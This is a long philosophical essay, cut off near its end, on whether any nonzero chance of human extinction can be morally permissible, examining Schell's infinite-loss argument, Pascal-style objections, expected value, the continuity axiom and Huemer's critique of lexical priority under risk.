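# Whether any nonzero probability of human extinction can be morally acceptable

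## What does it mean to call a chance of human extinction acceptable?

Human beings have always faced some chance of extinction, for example from an asteroid impact or a pandemic. Since 1945 they have also created such chances themselves. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, date this change to the first atomic bomb and list biological warfare, climate change and artificial intelligence among later sources. Some moral philosophers hold that nobody may knowingly impose any chance of extinction on humanity, whatever the benefit, while others hold that a small enough chance can be permissible when the benefit is large. "Acceptable", in this dispute, means morally permissible. A risk is not acceptable in this sense just because people tolerate it, since people often put up with risks that others had no right to impose on them.

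*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) starts with the example of a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger declines, and Häggström assumes any sane person would do the same.

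The passenger can easily refuse because several considerations all favour refusing, and changing the story shows how each matters separately. The first is how bad the outcome would be. If the worst result were a dented bumper, the passenger might say yes. The second is how likely it is. Häggström himself imagines a manoeuvre with a fatal probability of 10⁻³⁰ and says he would not object, since crossing a street is far more dangerous. It also matters who imposes the risk. This driver asks first and would die with the passengers, whereas a driver who jumped without asking would have wronged them even if the car landed safely. Finally, it matters who gains. Everyone in the car saves the five minutes, but the driver might instead be earning a bonus for speed while the passengers got nothing.

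Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release the language model GPT-5. He sees three differences, all of which he thinks call for more restraint than the taxi driver owes. Nobody had a reliable probability of catastrophe for the release. The stakes were larger on both sides, with many millions of customers to serve and eight billion lives to lose. And Altman had asked almost none of those eight billion people for permission. Häggström's conclusion about the stakes seems too quick. The possible loss is two billion times larger than in the taxi, but the possible benefit is larger too, and a defender of the release would dispute how the two compare.

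### Extinction, and who imposes it

Humanity goes extinct if all human beings die and leave no descendants. The definition mentions descendants because, as *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains, *Homo sapiens* could disappear by evolving into another species, and that alone would be no cause for concern. Greaves adds that humanity must end at some point, if only with the heat death of the universe, so people have reason to fear only an early end.

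An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's future potential. Greaves gives examples that leave many people alive: a nuclear war could reduce the survivors to subsistence, with no technological civilisation ever emerging again, or a totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. The probability of an existential catastrophe is therefore at least as high as the probability of extinction, and an estimate of one should not be used as an estimate of the other. Someone who rejects every chance of extinction has not thereby taken a position on chances of permanent tyranny.

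To impose a risk is to do something that creates or increases it for other people. Nobody imposes the risk of an asteroid impact, so a government that refuses to pay for asteroid detection is failing to reduce a danger it did not create. Many moral theories give weight to this difference. *Deontological Ethics* (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that holding a baby's head under water is killing it, while leaving it face down in a puddle is failing to save it. Critics answer that failing to prevent an easily preventable death is just as blameworthy as killing. Whoever is right, the dispute over acceptable risk is mainly about imposing risk, and a prohibition on imposing extinction risk does not by itself require anyone to spend money on asteroid defence.

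Risks also differ in how much choice they leave to the people exposed. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts societal risks, such as those from liquefied natural gas plants, with individual risks, such as those from eating saturated fat. People more or less choose individual risks, but societies tend to impose societal risks on them. A chance of human extinction is an extreme societal risk because people can't move away from it as they could from a gas plant.

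### What the probability is a probability of

Engineers can estimate a well-tested machine part's chance of failure from long records of failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) contrasts this with a new type of component, for which there are only expert estimates that need continual revision. Extinction is even harder to estimate, because anyone who looks for past extinctions of humanity would find none however dangerous the past had been. Vold and Harris conclude that claims about how or when such events might occur are subjective and that nobody can verify them empirically.

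A probability of extinction is a degree of belief that reflects how strongly the available evidence supports the claim that extinction will happen. Greaves calls this evidential probability. It changes as new evidence comes in, and two people with different evidence can correctly arrive at different figures. The probabilities that heads of AI companies give for an AI catastrophe are also degrees of belief, not measurements.

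The first nuclear test shows why the distinction matters. Before the Trinity detonation of July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and thought it very unlikely, but according to Häggström they ended their report by writing that the state of the argument "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". Physicists now know that ignition was impossible, so in that sense the test never endangered anyone. But on the evidence available in 1945 the probability was above zero, and the people in charge knew that when they went ahead. If permissibility depends on what an agent has reason to believe when acting, the later discovery does not make their decision permissible.

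Someone who forbids every chance of extinction only needs to know that the probability is above zero, which is usually easy to establish. Someone who allows chances below a limit needs an estimate of the probability, or at least an upper bound, and for new technologies there may be no good one.

### The two views

The absolutist view is that knowingly imposing any chance of human extinction is wrong, whatever the benefit. The threshold view is that an act can be permissible if its chance of leading to extinction is below some nonzero limit and its benefit is large enough. "Chance" here means the probability on the agent's evidence. On the threshold view, imposing even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction could still be wrong if the only benefit were a better razor.

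Absolutists make a universal claim, so one convincing example of a permissible act with *p* above zero refutes them. Their opponents make a weaker claim that is easier to defend, but it gives no guidance until someone specifies *t*.

The absolutist view rules out "any" chance of extinction, but it is unclear what that covers. Häggström remarks that whenever he crosses a street there is some chance, which he puts above 10⁻³⁰, that he starts a chain of events ending in global catastrophe. His example is Sarajevo in 1914, where wrong turns and chance meetings led to a world war. If "any chance" includes cases like this, absolutists forbid crossing the street, and presumably also staying at home, which has remote consequences too. An absolutist can answer by prohibiting only chances that the agent could have avoided, or chances that arise through some identifiable mechanism. An observation by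 Greaves supports narrowing the rule. Helping a person across the road might affect who is later born and so bring about a permanent dictatorship a century on, but declining to help might equally do so, and nobody can tell which. Such chances seem to give no reason either way. But the absolutist then has to say which chances count, and gives up the simplicity that was a large part of the view's appeal.

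The threshold view leaves open what the limit applies to. Suppose the limit is 2%, a figure Häggström uses for the sake of argument, and applies to each act. An AI company would then be allowed to release one model after another, each with a 2% chance of causing extinction, and so would its competitors. If the chances are independent, the probability that humanity survives falls below one half at the 35th release. Applying the limit to each actor instead slows this build-up but doesn't stop it. Five companies that each use up a 2% allowance produce a combined chance of about 9.6%. A limit on the total risk avoids the build-up, but someone must decide how to divide the allowance among companies and countries, and how much to leave for later generations.

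### Expected value and moral constraints

Much of the case for tolerating some risk relies on expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Suppose that each person in the taxi has forty years left to live, or about 21 million minutes. A 1% chance of death is then an expected loss of 210,000 minutes per person, while the jump saves only five. If a minute saved counts for as much as a minute of life lost (a crude assumption), the jump would break even at a probability of death of roughly one in four million. Häggström's taxi case therefore cannot decide between the two views, because both reject the jump at 1%. They disagree only when the risk is much smaller or the benefit much larger.

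The same arithmetic makes small probabilities of extinction look large. Häggström multiplies a one-in-a-million chance by eight billion people and gets 8,000 expected deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "risk" can mean either the probability of an unwanted event or its expectation value, so the same situation can be described as "one in a million," which sounds negligible, or as "8,000 expected deaths," which does not. Häggström gives the 8,000 serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about whether it is sound to multiply very small probabilities by very large losses.

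Someone who judges risks by expected value alone is not an absolutist, unless they count extinction as infinitely bad. The highest probability they would accept depends on the benefit. A large enough benefit could justify any probability short of certainty, and a trivial benefit might not justify even a tiny one.

Absolutists often have a different kind of reason in mind, a moral constraint. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, use the term for moral restrictions that may require a person not to bring about the most good, and that do not stem from special relationships such as friendship or family. The standard illustration is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Nearly everyone thinks the killing would be wrong, even though it would save more lives. Such a constraint rules out an option even when its benefits outweigh its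 harms.

Constraints need not be absolute. McNaughton and Rawling mention the traditional Roman Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, and also philosophers who think a constraint may be broken when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe. In *Deontology*, Rawling calls prohibitions that hold only up to a certain point "threshold constraints". A threshold constraint no longer holds when enough is at stake, whereas the threshold view sets a limit on probability. A moderate defender of constraints would break one to prevent a catastrophe, but here the constraint itself protects against catastrophe, so the exception could apply only where the alternative is comparably terrible, such as a different, larger chance of extinction.

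Killing people is also different from risking their deaths. Few people would dispute that it is wrong to kill everyone, but it does not follow that it is wrong to do anything with a minute chance of killing everyone. Running over a pedestrian is wrong, and that does not make it wrong to drive. Absolutists have to explain why the prohibition on causing extinction extends to every chance of causing it, when the prohibition on killing one person plainly does not extend that far.

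### Why extinction would be bad

Part of the explanation may lie in what makes extinction bad, and accounts of that differ. On the simplest account, it is bad because everyone alive would die and because of the suffering involved. Another account adds the loss of all the people who would have lived later. Others add the end of humanity's projects, meaning the science, art and institutions that each generation passes on, expecting someone to continue them.

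Philosophers sort these accounts by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process, while on further-loss views the state that follows is bad as well. If everyone freely chose to have no children and the last people died in comfortable old age, an equivalence theorist would find nothing to regret, but a further-loss theorist might still see an enormous tragedy.

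The same division appears in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because only the second prevents all future generations from existing. On an equivalence view, the badness rises only with the number of deaths, while on a further-loss view it also rises sharply when the last person dies.

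On the account based on deaths, extinction is worse than other catastrophes only in scale. The last people might suffer more because they would know that no one was coming after them, but this is still the suffering of living people and a difference of degree. On the accounts based on future people and on unfinished projects, extinction is worse in kind, because it destroys something that a catastrophe with enough survivors would leave intact. How much worse depends partly on whether the lives of possible future people count. On an impersonal view they do, and their loss can far outweigh everything else. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count, and Greaves says it is less clear how bad extinction then is. She also reports that some philosophers deny that early extinction would be bad overall, for example because of what humans do to other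 animals. Most people who hold this view still condemn killing everyone to bring extinction about.

The expected toll depends heavily on which account is used. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of 10¹⁶ potential future people on Earth. Using that figure instead of the present population raises the expected toll of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from 8,000 to 10 billion. Häggström has nonetheless come to regard future lives as an impractical detour in arguing about AI, because he thinks the people now alive are reason enough to act.

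The reason extinction is bad also affects how coherent the absolutist view is. If extinction is bad only because of the deaths, a war that kills 99% of humanity is very nearly as bad, and it is hard to see why every chance of extinction should be forbidden while chances of such a war may be weighed against benefits. A consistent absolutist of this sort would be pushed towards forbidding any chance of any death, including the chance that comes with driving. Further-loss views give a reason to draw the line at extinction, but not yet a reason to forbid every chance of it, because a loss can be different in kind and still finite. On the estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, a 10⁻³⁰ probability of extinction means an expected loss of a hundred-trillionth of a life. To rule that out as well, an absolutist needs either a loss whose expected size does not shrink with its probability or a constraint that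 does not depend on the size of the loss.

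## If extinction is infinitely bad, is every risk of it forbidden?

A loss whose expected size does not shrink with its probability would have to be infinite, and a well-known argument about nuclear war treats extinction as a loss of that kind. Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, gathered what scientists then knew about the effects of a full-scale nuclear war, including damage to the ozone layer, and concluded that such a war could end the human species. He did not claim that it would. The adversaries might hold back some of their weapons, or the ecosphere might prove resilient, and he granted that there were substantial reasons to think extinction unlikely. In his view the low probability made no moral difference. His argument has six steps:

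1. A full-scale nuclear war might cause human extinction, so the probability that it would do so is above zero.
2. Extinction would be an infinite loss.
3. Any fraction of an infinite loss, however small, is still infinite.
4. The moral weight of a risk is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.
5. So a possible extinction has the same moral weight as a certain one.
6. So nobody has the right to gamble with human survival, whatever the gamble might win.

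Schell leaves step 4 unstated, but without it the arithmetic in step 3 has no moral bearing. He calls the arithmetic an analogy and describes the stake as infinite "humanly speaking", so he may not have meant it literally. He also gives a reason that needs no arithmetic: after losing this gamble, nobody would ever get another chance. That is a good reason for extra caution, but it doesn't make the loss infinite. One person's death is irreversible too, and people accept small chances of it every day. The claim that a possible extinction and a certain one are morally the same depends on the loss being infinite.

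Martin, an early critic, instead challenged the first step, arguing in *The fate of extinction arguments* that Schell's case for a significant possibility of extinction does not stand up to examination. If the other steps are sound, this reply fails unless it shows that the probability is exactly zero. Lowering the probability from one in ten to one in a billion would leave the expected loss unchanged. Absolutists need an argument that works however small the probability is, but this feature is also what makes the argument fail.

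### Three ways to stop an asteroid

Let *p* be the probability that an act leads to extinction, and *b* the finite value of what happens if it does not. If extinction has a value of minus infinity, the expected value of the act is

*p* × (−∞) + (1 − *p*) × *b* = −∞, for every *p* above zero.

The calculation uses the usual rules for arithmetic with infinity. A positive number times infinity is infinity, a finite number plus infinity is infinity, and zero times infinity is zero. An alternative with no chance of extinction therefore has a finite expected value and is better than every risky act, however large *b* is. The formula gives this absolutist prohibition only when a perfectly safe alternative exists.

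Suppose an asteroid will certainly wipe out humanity unless someone deflects it. Engineers have three methods that are sure to work, but each might cause extinction in another way. The chance of this is 20% for the first method, 1% for the second and 1 in 100 million for the third. This case adapts one from Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority*, in which a doctor treating a fatal disease chooses among three medicines with the same three chances of killing the patient.

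The engineers should obviously use the third method. But all three methods have an expected value of minus infinity, and so does doing nothing, so the formula gives no reason to prefer a risk of 1 in 100 million to a risk of 20%, or even to certain extinction.

Smith, following the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach, rejects the view that all four options are wrong and humanity faces a tragic dilemma. Under the rule of maximising expected value, an option is permissible if no alternative has a higher expected value. Since all four options tie, all four are permissible, including letting the asteroid hit. So when no option is perfectly safe, a premise meant to forbid every risk of extinction permits all of them.

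Other harms also make no difference to the calculation. Suppose the third method has two versions, one that drops debris that kills a million people and one that hurts nobody. The calculation gives both a value of minus infinity. How extinction happens doesn't matter either, since a painless end and one that follows years of torture both have the lowest possible value.

Schell's recommendation runs into this difficulty. He wanted governments to withdraw the nuclear threat without delay. But later in the same book he points out that nations could rebuild destroyed arsenals, perhaps within months, and that burning the factories and blueprints would not bring lasting safety, because people would still know the physics. Disarmament would therefore lower the probability of extinction but not to zero, so by steps 3 and 4 a disarmed world has the same expected value as an armed one.

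### The comparison with Pascal's Wager

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if they think God's existence is improbable. If God exists, believers gain an infinite reward, and they give up only something finite by believing. Belief therefore has infinite expected value if there is any positive probability that God exists. Schell's argument has the same form, with an infinite loss in place of the infinite reward, and is open to the same objections.

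One of them concerns strategies that leave the choice to chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains that someone could toss a coin and try to believe in God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss is worth as much as trying to believe outright. Going out for a hamburger instead has the same value, because the person might still end up believing. The asteroid case is the counterpart for losses.

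The "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager is that Pascal considered only one god. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way, and a jealous god might punish people for believing in a rival. Extinction likewise has more than one possible cause, and a policy that guards against one may bring on another. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, makes this point about climate change. The economist Martin Weitzman had argued that a small chance of ten or twenty degrees of warming could dominate a cost-benefit analysis, because the loss might be essentially infinite. Rendall replies that this argument, taken literally, gives no guidance. High emissions might set off runaway warming, but cutting emissions might cause a worldwide depression, then militarist governments, then nuclear war. The second outcome is far less likely than the first, but the difference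 in likelihood doesn't matter if both losses are infinite.

A third objection is that Pascal's argument gives no reason to act to people who assign God's existence a probability of zero, since zero times infinity is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* reports that the argument also fails for people whose probability is a vague range that includes zero. The philosopher Susanna Rinard answers that the range for something that might or might not be the case must exclude zero. This objection is weaker against Schell, because nuclear weapons exist and have known physical effects, and few informed people would put the probability that a nuclear war causes extinction at exactly zero. But Schell has less support than Pascal for the premise that the stakes are infinite. Pascal had a theological reason to call the reward infinite, which is that it lasts for ever,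 while Schell offers only the thought that extinction would end all human purposes.

### Repairs that restore a ranking

Defenders of Pascal have worked out ways to rank options that all involve an infinite outcome, and an absolutist can borrow them.

The simplest approach is to compare the probabilities directly. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed that when two acts offer different chances of the same infinite prize, a person should choose the act with the higher chance. For an infinite loss, the person should choose the act with the lower chance, which here is the third way of deflecting the asteroid. Critics called the principle ad hoc. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, finds it plausible but agrees that it needs a place in a general account of preference.

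Bartha's own proposal, relative utilities, is meant to provide one. He uses ratios that compare how far two outcomes lie from a common reference point, instead of assigning each outcome its own number. In the asteroid case, extinction can be the reference point and certain survival the standard. A method with a 20% chance of extinction then scores 0.8, because it gets 80% of the way from extinction to certain survival.

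Multi-part utilities give each outcome two numbers, one for whether humanity survives and one for everything else. The first number determines which of two options is better, and the second matters only if the first numbers are equal. If extinction has the value (−1, 0), a 20% chance of it has the expected value (−0.2, 0).

| Option | Chance of extinction | Expected value with extinction at −∞ | Relative utility | Two-part value |
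|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third method | 1 in 100 million | −∞ | 0.99999999 | (−0.00000001, 0) |
| Second method | 1% | −∞ | 0.99 | (−0.01, 0) |
| First method | 20% | −∞ | 0.8 | (−0.2, 0) |
| Do nothing | 100% | −∞ | 0 | (−1, 0) |

Both scales rank the options correctly, and the two-part scale also counts the deaths of the million people under the debris in its second number. Another fix is to replace ∞ with an infinite number from a richer number system, often written ω. Half of ω is still infinite but smaller than ω, so a smaller chance of extinction is again less bad.

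Alan Hájek, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, objects that repairs of this last kind, and two-part values as well, are unfaithful to Pascal. If salvation is worth ω, something worth ω + 1 would be better, whereas Pascal thought that nothing could surpass salvation. Absolutists about extinction can dismiss this objection because they need not claim that extinction is the worst thing conceivable, and many would agree that endless torture for everyone would be worse.

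The relative and two-part scales contradict step 5, the claim that a possible extinction and a certain one are morally the same, because on these scales a 1% chance of extinction weighs a hundredth as much as certain extinction. Under every repair, the engineers must also use the third method, even though this means knowingly imposing a chance of extinction. The rule has changed from "every risk of extinction is forbidden" to "choose the least risky option". The two rules agree when some option carries no risk. Otherwise, the second rule requires people to take the smallest available risk, however large it is. If the safest method had a 20% chance of causing extinction, the engineers would have to use it.

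The second rule is still extremely demanding. Suppose one method has an extinction probability of 1 in 100 million and would also cause a famine that kills a billion people, while another has a probability of 1.001 in 100 million and would otherwise kill nobody. The rule requires choosing the first method, even though its extinction risk is lower by only one in 100 billion, or less than a tenth of one expected death among the eight billion people now alive. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt lexical priority, the claim that extinction outranks all other harms.

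### If a good future could be infinitely valuable

So far only the loss has been infinite. But if losing humanity's future could be infinitely bad, having it might be infinitely good. Suppose that a new technology has a 1% chance of causing extinction, a 5% chance of securing a future of infinite value, and otherwise only finite effects. Its expected value is

0.01 × (−∞) + 0.05 × (+∞) + a finite amount,

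and this sum has no answer. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, because any answer would lead to a contradiction. (If it were 0, then, since infinity plus one is still infinity, it would also have to be 1.) Nobody can then compare the technology with anything, including leaving it alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this result as decision-theoretic paralysis. A small probability of each infinite outcome is enough to produce it.

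An absolutist may answer that the infinite loss and the infinite gain are the same quantity counted twice, since extinction is infinitely bad only because it takes away an infinitely good future. If so, we can assign extinction a value of zero and survival a value of plus infinity, and nothing is undefined. But in the asteroid case, all three methods leave some chance of survival, so they all have an expected value of plus infinity and tie again.

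The repairs remove the paralysis, but absolutists will not like the result. If extinction is worth −ω and the best future +ω, the technology is worth 0.04ω, an infinite net gain. People who started from the infinite badness of extinction would then have to recommend accepting a 1% chance of it. The recommendation could reverse if the two infinities were not equally large, but absolutists would still be weighing chances against each other, which they set out to avoid. To avoid it, they would have to explain why extinction can be infinitely bad when no future can be infinitely good.

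### How many lives are at stake?

The deaths of the eight billion people now alive would be a finite loss, and the usual estimates of how many people could live later are finite too. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future people on Earth assumes a billion people alive at any time, for a billion years, each living for a century. His estimates are much higher if humanity settles other galaxies or runs minds on computers. Häggström notes that under some of these estimates, which must exceed 10⁴² people, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction would mean trillions of expected deaths. He thinks it would be completely impractical to take such calculations literally when crossing a street.

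Finite estimates rank the three ways of deflecting the asteroid without any special machinery. Counting only people now alive, the expected losses are 1.6 billion lives, 80 million lives and 80 lives. With 10¹⁶ future people they are two quadrillion, 100 trillion and 100 million. The second set of numbers is enormous, and would justify great sacrifices to reduce the risk. It does not justify a prohibition on every risk, because a finite loss still shrinks with its probability. Rendall also takes the loss from extinction to be enormous but finite, and thinks this is what makes precaution possible, because probabilities then matter. (He goes on to use the point in defence of Hans Jonas, a philosopher who held that nobody may stake humanity's existence.)

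Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, raise the possibility that the future contains infinitely many beings whose lives have value, and infinite total value or disvalue. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, points out that, according to modern cosmology, the world might well contain infinitely many happy and sad people.

An infinite universe gives little support to Schell's view, however. If infinitely many people live happy lives elsewhere, human extinction doesn't change the total value, since infinity minus 10¹⁶ is still infinity. Bostrom worries that, according to theories which add up value, it would then make no ethical difference what anyone does. Extinction would be an infinite loss only if humanity's own future were infinite. The heat death of the universe, which Greaves gives as the latest possible end of humanity, counts against that.

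Still, physicists could be wrong about the distant future, and it would be rash to give an endless human future a probability of exactly zero. If the probability is one in a billion, Schell's multiplication still makes the expected loss from extinction infinite. I do not see how finite estimates alone could avoid this result, since they cover only the other 999,999,999 cases. But the earlier problems then return. Every option with some chance of extinction ties, and extinction might prevent an infinite harm as well as cause one, because an endless future might also contain endless misery, as Tarsney and Wilkinson allow.

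### The continuity axiom

Many decision theorists would reject the idea of an infinite loss, however many people are at stake, because they accept the continuity axiom. Under this axiom, if *A* is better than *B*, and *B* is better than *C*, then some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B* for certain.

Let *A* be a world in which humanity survives and has a cure for the common cold, *B* the same world without the cure, and *C* extinction. By the axiom, there is some nonzero probability of extinction at which a gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*. If the cure is worth a thousand lives and extinction would lose 10¹⁶, that probability is about one in ten trillion. If extinction is infinitely bad, no such probability exists, because the gamble is worth minus infinity at every nonzero probability of extinction and as much as *A* at zero, so it never equals *B*.

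The main theoretical reason to accept continuity is that it helps to justify the use of expected value. Bartha sets out the standard theorem that if a person's preferences satisfy continuity and four other axioms, numbers can represent those preferences so that the value of every gamble equals its expected value. Without the axioms, that result no longer follows. The philosopher Edward McClennen used this point against Pascal, who needs both infinite value and the rule of maximising expected value, and the same objection applies equally to steps 2 and 4 of Schell's argument. Ordinary choices also give a reason to accept continuity. Smith observes that many people would willingly take a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, knowing that the drive might kill someone. They seem to accept continuity for headaches and deaths, and it is fair to ask why extinction should be different.

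Hájek and others deny that rationality requires continuity. Smith thinks it far from obvious that every acceptable moral view must satisfy it, because many people would say that a severe enough outcome is never worth risking for a minor benefit, whatever the probabilities. An absolutist can add that the axiom begs the question, because applied to extinction it is the claim that some chance of extinction is worth running for some benefit, which is very close to the threshold view. This seems right. The axiom shows what the two sides disagree about, but someone who already doubts that any such trade is acceptable will doubt the axiom for the same reason.

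Rejecting continuity does not save Schell's argument, because Bartha shows that infinite values also violate two other axioms, which are much harder to give up. The first requires people to prefer the gamble with the better chance of the better outcome, but infinite values make a 20% chance of extinction tie with a 1% chance. The second requires people to prefer a gamble in which a better outcome replaces a worse one at the same probability, but infinite values make the deflection that kills a million people tie with the one that kills nobody. People who reject only continuity arrive at multi-part utilities, and so at the rule of choosing the least risky option. To hold that every chance of extinction is as bad as certain extinction, they would also have to deny that a smaller chance of it is better than a larger one.

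## Can survival outrank every other good without being infinitely valuable?

The two-part scale in the asteroid case ranks survival above everything else using only finite numbers. Philosophers call this kind of ranking lexical priority. Smith notes that John Rawls coined the term in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he explained what a society should do when its principles of justice compete. Rawls ordered the principles much as a dictionary orders words, where every word beginning with "a" comes before every word beginning with "b", whatever letters follow. On his view, a just state secures basic liberties before it turns to the distribution of wealth, so no amount of wealth could justify taking a basic liberty away.

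Someone can believe that no amount of wealth, health or knowledge outweighs avoiding extinction without thinking that extinction is infinitely bad. Smith illustrates this with a view on which a headache matters morally only once people have taken proper precautions against loss of life, rather than counting as a tiny fraction of a death. In the same way, a cure for dementia would count for a great deal in choosing between two options, but only if they were equally safe for humanity.

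Few people would reject this ranking when the outcomes are certain, but that gives little support to the same ranking under risk. If everyone is about to die, nobody will be left to enjoy the wealth or use the knowledge, except perhaps one generation that lives splendidly before the end. But if a technology has a 1% chance of causing extinction, it also has a 99% chance of leaving billions of people alive to benefit from it. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) defines lexical priority only for certainty. Under this definition, a person who knows that an act has a particular feature has a stronger reason against it than any amount of the lesser good could provide for it. The definition leaves open what to do when the act only might have that feature, as is the case for everyone who makes decisions about extinction.

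### Why the lack of a common scale is not enough

People who say that survival must not be traded for wealth sometimes mean that the two share no common scale, which philosophers call incommensurability. A reader of Fake Nous, Huemer's blog, suggests that comparing torture with specks of dust in the eye may be like asking whether the number 1 is larger than the letter A.

Incommensurability and lexical priority are different claims. If survival has lexical priority over wealth, the two can be compared and survival comes first, whereas if they are incommensurable, there is no common measure for comparing them. Someone choosing between a career in medicine and a career in music may find that neither is better and that they are not equally good, and may reasonably choose either. If survival and wealth were related in this way, a risky act that made people richer would not be worse than the safe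 alternative, so incommensurability would give no ground for prohibiting it.

A prohibition needs a further premise, for instance that nobody may sacrifice one good for another when the two have no common measure. But this premise would also forbid a government from taking money from hospitals to pay for asteroid detection, since that sacrifices health for survival. An absolutist could restrict the premise so that people may give up health for survival but never the reverse, though the restricted premise is just lexical priority.

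### Huemer's three options

Suppose that a new technology would bring great wealth and health but has a probability *p* of causing extinction, while leaving it alone brings no benefit and no risk. Huemer argues that anyone who gives one consideration lexical priority must take one of three positions on such a choice:

- **Zero risk tolerance:** the technology is impermissible whenever *p* is above zero.
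- **Maximal risk tolerance:** it is permissible whenever *p* is below one, if the benefits are large enough.
- **A risk threshold:** it is impermissible above some limit *t* between zero and one, and permissible below *t* if the benefits are large enough.

Huemer objects to zero tolerance because almost everything has a nonzero probability. If keeping promises had absolute priority, every act would be wrong, because any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. Combined with zero tolerance, her view would require closing the criminal courts, since no jury is ever completely certain.

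Zero tolerance is just as demanding when the overriding reason favours an act. Huemer applies it to Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods can make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. On that view, all charitable money should go to art schools and none to people whose lives are barely worth living, because almost anyone who received training and a salary would have some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece. The same reasoning about survival would require a government to move a hospital's funding to asteroid detection if that lowered the chance of extinction by one part in a trillion. Rawls's ordering avoids this result to the extent that a state can fully secure the basic liberties and then turn to wealth. Nobody can ever fully secure survival, so a government that strictly put it first might never get round to anything else.

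Maximal tolerance has the opposite fault, since the priority almost never applies. Hardly anything has a probability of exactly one, so a large enough benefit could justify even a 99% chance of extinction. People who rank survival first because extinction would be so terrible would reject that result.

A threshold seems more sensible, but it leads to the agglomeration problem. Suppose the limit is 1%, and two acts each carry an independent 0.8% chance of extinction and bring large benefits. Each act is permissible, but doing both is impermissible because the combined chance of extinction is about 1.6% (1 − 0.992 × 0.992). Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if it is right to do *A* whether or not one does *B*, and right to do *B* whether or not one does *A*, then it is right to do both.

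The words "whether or not" rule out some apparent counterexamples. A bomb disposal officer might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but set it off by cutting both. Cutting both is then wrong, but this is not a counterexample, because cutting the red wire is right only if the blue one stays intact. The two 0.8% acts are different from cutting the wires, because neither makes the other more dangerous.

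Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, had already raised the problem with two skiers who are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. A rescuer who may shoot only culpable attackers could be confident enough of each skier's guilt to shoot either one, but not confident enough that both are guilty to shoot both. (This is Michael Smith, not the Martin Smith who wrote *How to Model Lexical Priority*.)

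### Can the limit apply to the total?

One reply is to apply the limit to sequences of acts as well as to single acts, so that the second 0.8% act becomes impermissible once someone has done the first. Huemer answers with the example of a court system that convicts people only when their chance of being innocent is a thousandth of the limit. Over millions of trials, the chance of punishing at least one innocent person would still far exceed the limit. Similarly, if the limit on extinction risk is 1% and each act carries a thousandth of that risk, the combined risk is just under the limit after 1,005 acts and exceeds it after one more.

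Huemer also asks whose acts belong in the total. If everyone's acts count, what a person may do depends on what strangers have already done. If only the person's own acts count, two jurors in the same trial might need different standards of proof because one has served on more juries.

A limit on total risk is more plausible for extinction than for criminal trials. Convicting one defendant does not endanger the next, so it would be odd for earlier verdicts to raise the standard of proof. Acts that risk extinction all threaten the same people with the same loss, so it is natural to ask how much risk those people face altogether. But suppose humanity has survived the first 0.8% act. The second act adds 0.8%, and the earlier danger can no longer hurt anyone. A limit on future risk alone would permit the second act, and later a third, while a limit that also counted past risks would forbid people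 to take a chance no greater than the one their predecessors took, just because their predecessors had taken it.

The philosophers Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch suggested limiting the risk to each individual instead. This suits criminal courts fairly well, since a court system is almost certain to punish some innocent people but has only a small chance of punishing any particular one. Huemer objects that the proposal ranks some acts absurdly. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian or by destroying one of ten cities, picked at random, with a million civilians in each. Shooting the man exceeds the limit, but destroying a city doesn't, because each civilian has only a 10% chance of living in the city picked. The proposal also doesn't solve the problem for extinction. Because extinction kills everyone,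 the two 0.8% acts together expose each person to a risk of about 1.6%.

Huemer concludes that people should give up lexical priority. If certain extinction counts against an act with some finite weight *W*, then a probability *p* of extinction counts against it with weight *p* × *W*. The combined risk from two acts that each carry a 0.8% chance of extinction then weighs nearly twice as much as the risk from one, and there is no limit for it to cross. *W* can be so large that only an extraordinary benefit would justify a 1% risk. The drawback is that a large enough benefit would always justify it.

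### Formal models that keep the priority

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, replies that decision theory has resources for handling lexical priority that have been overlooked. One is multi-part utility, the kind of scale used to rank the ways of deflecting the asteroid. Smith builds on his proposal.

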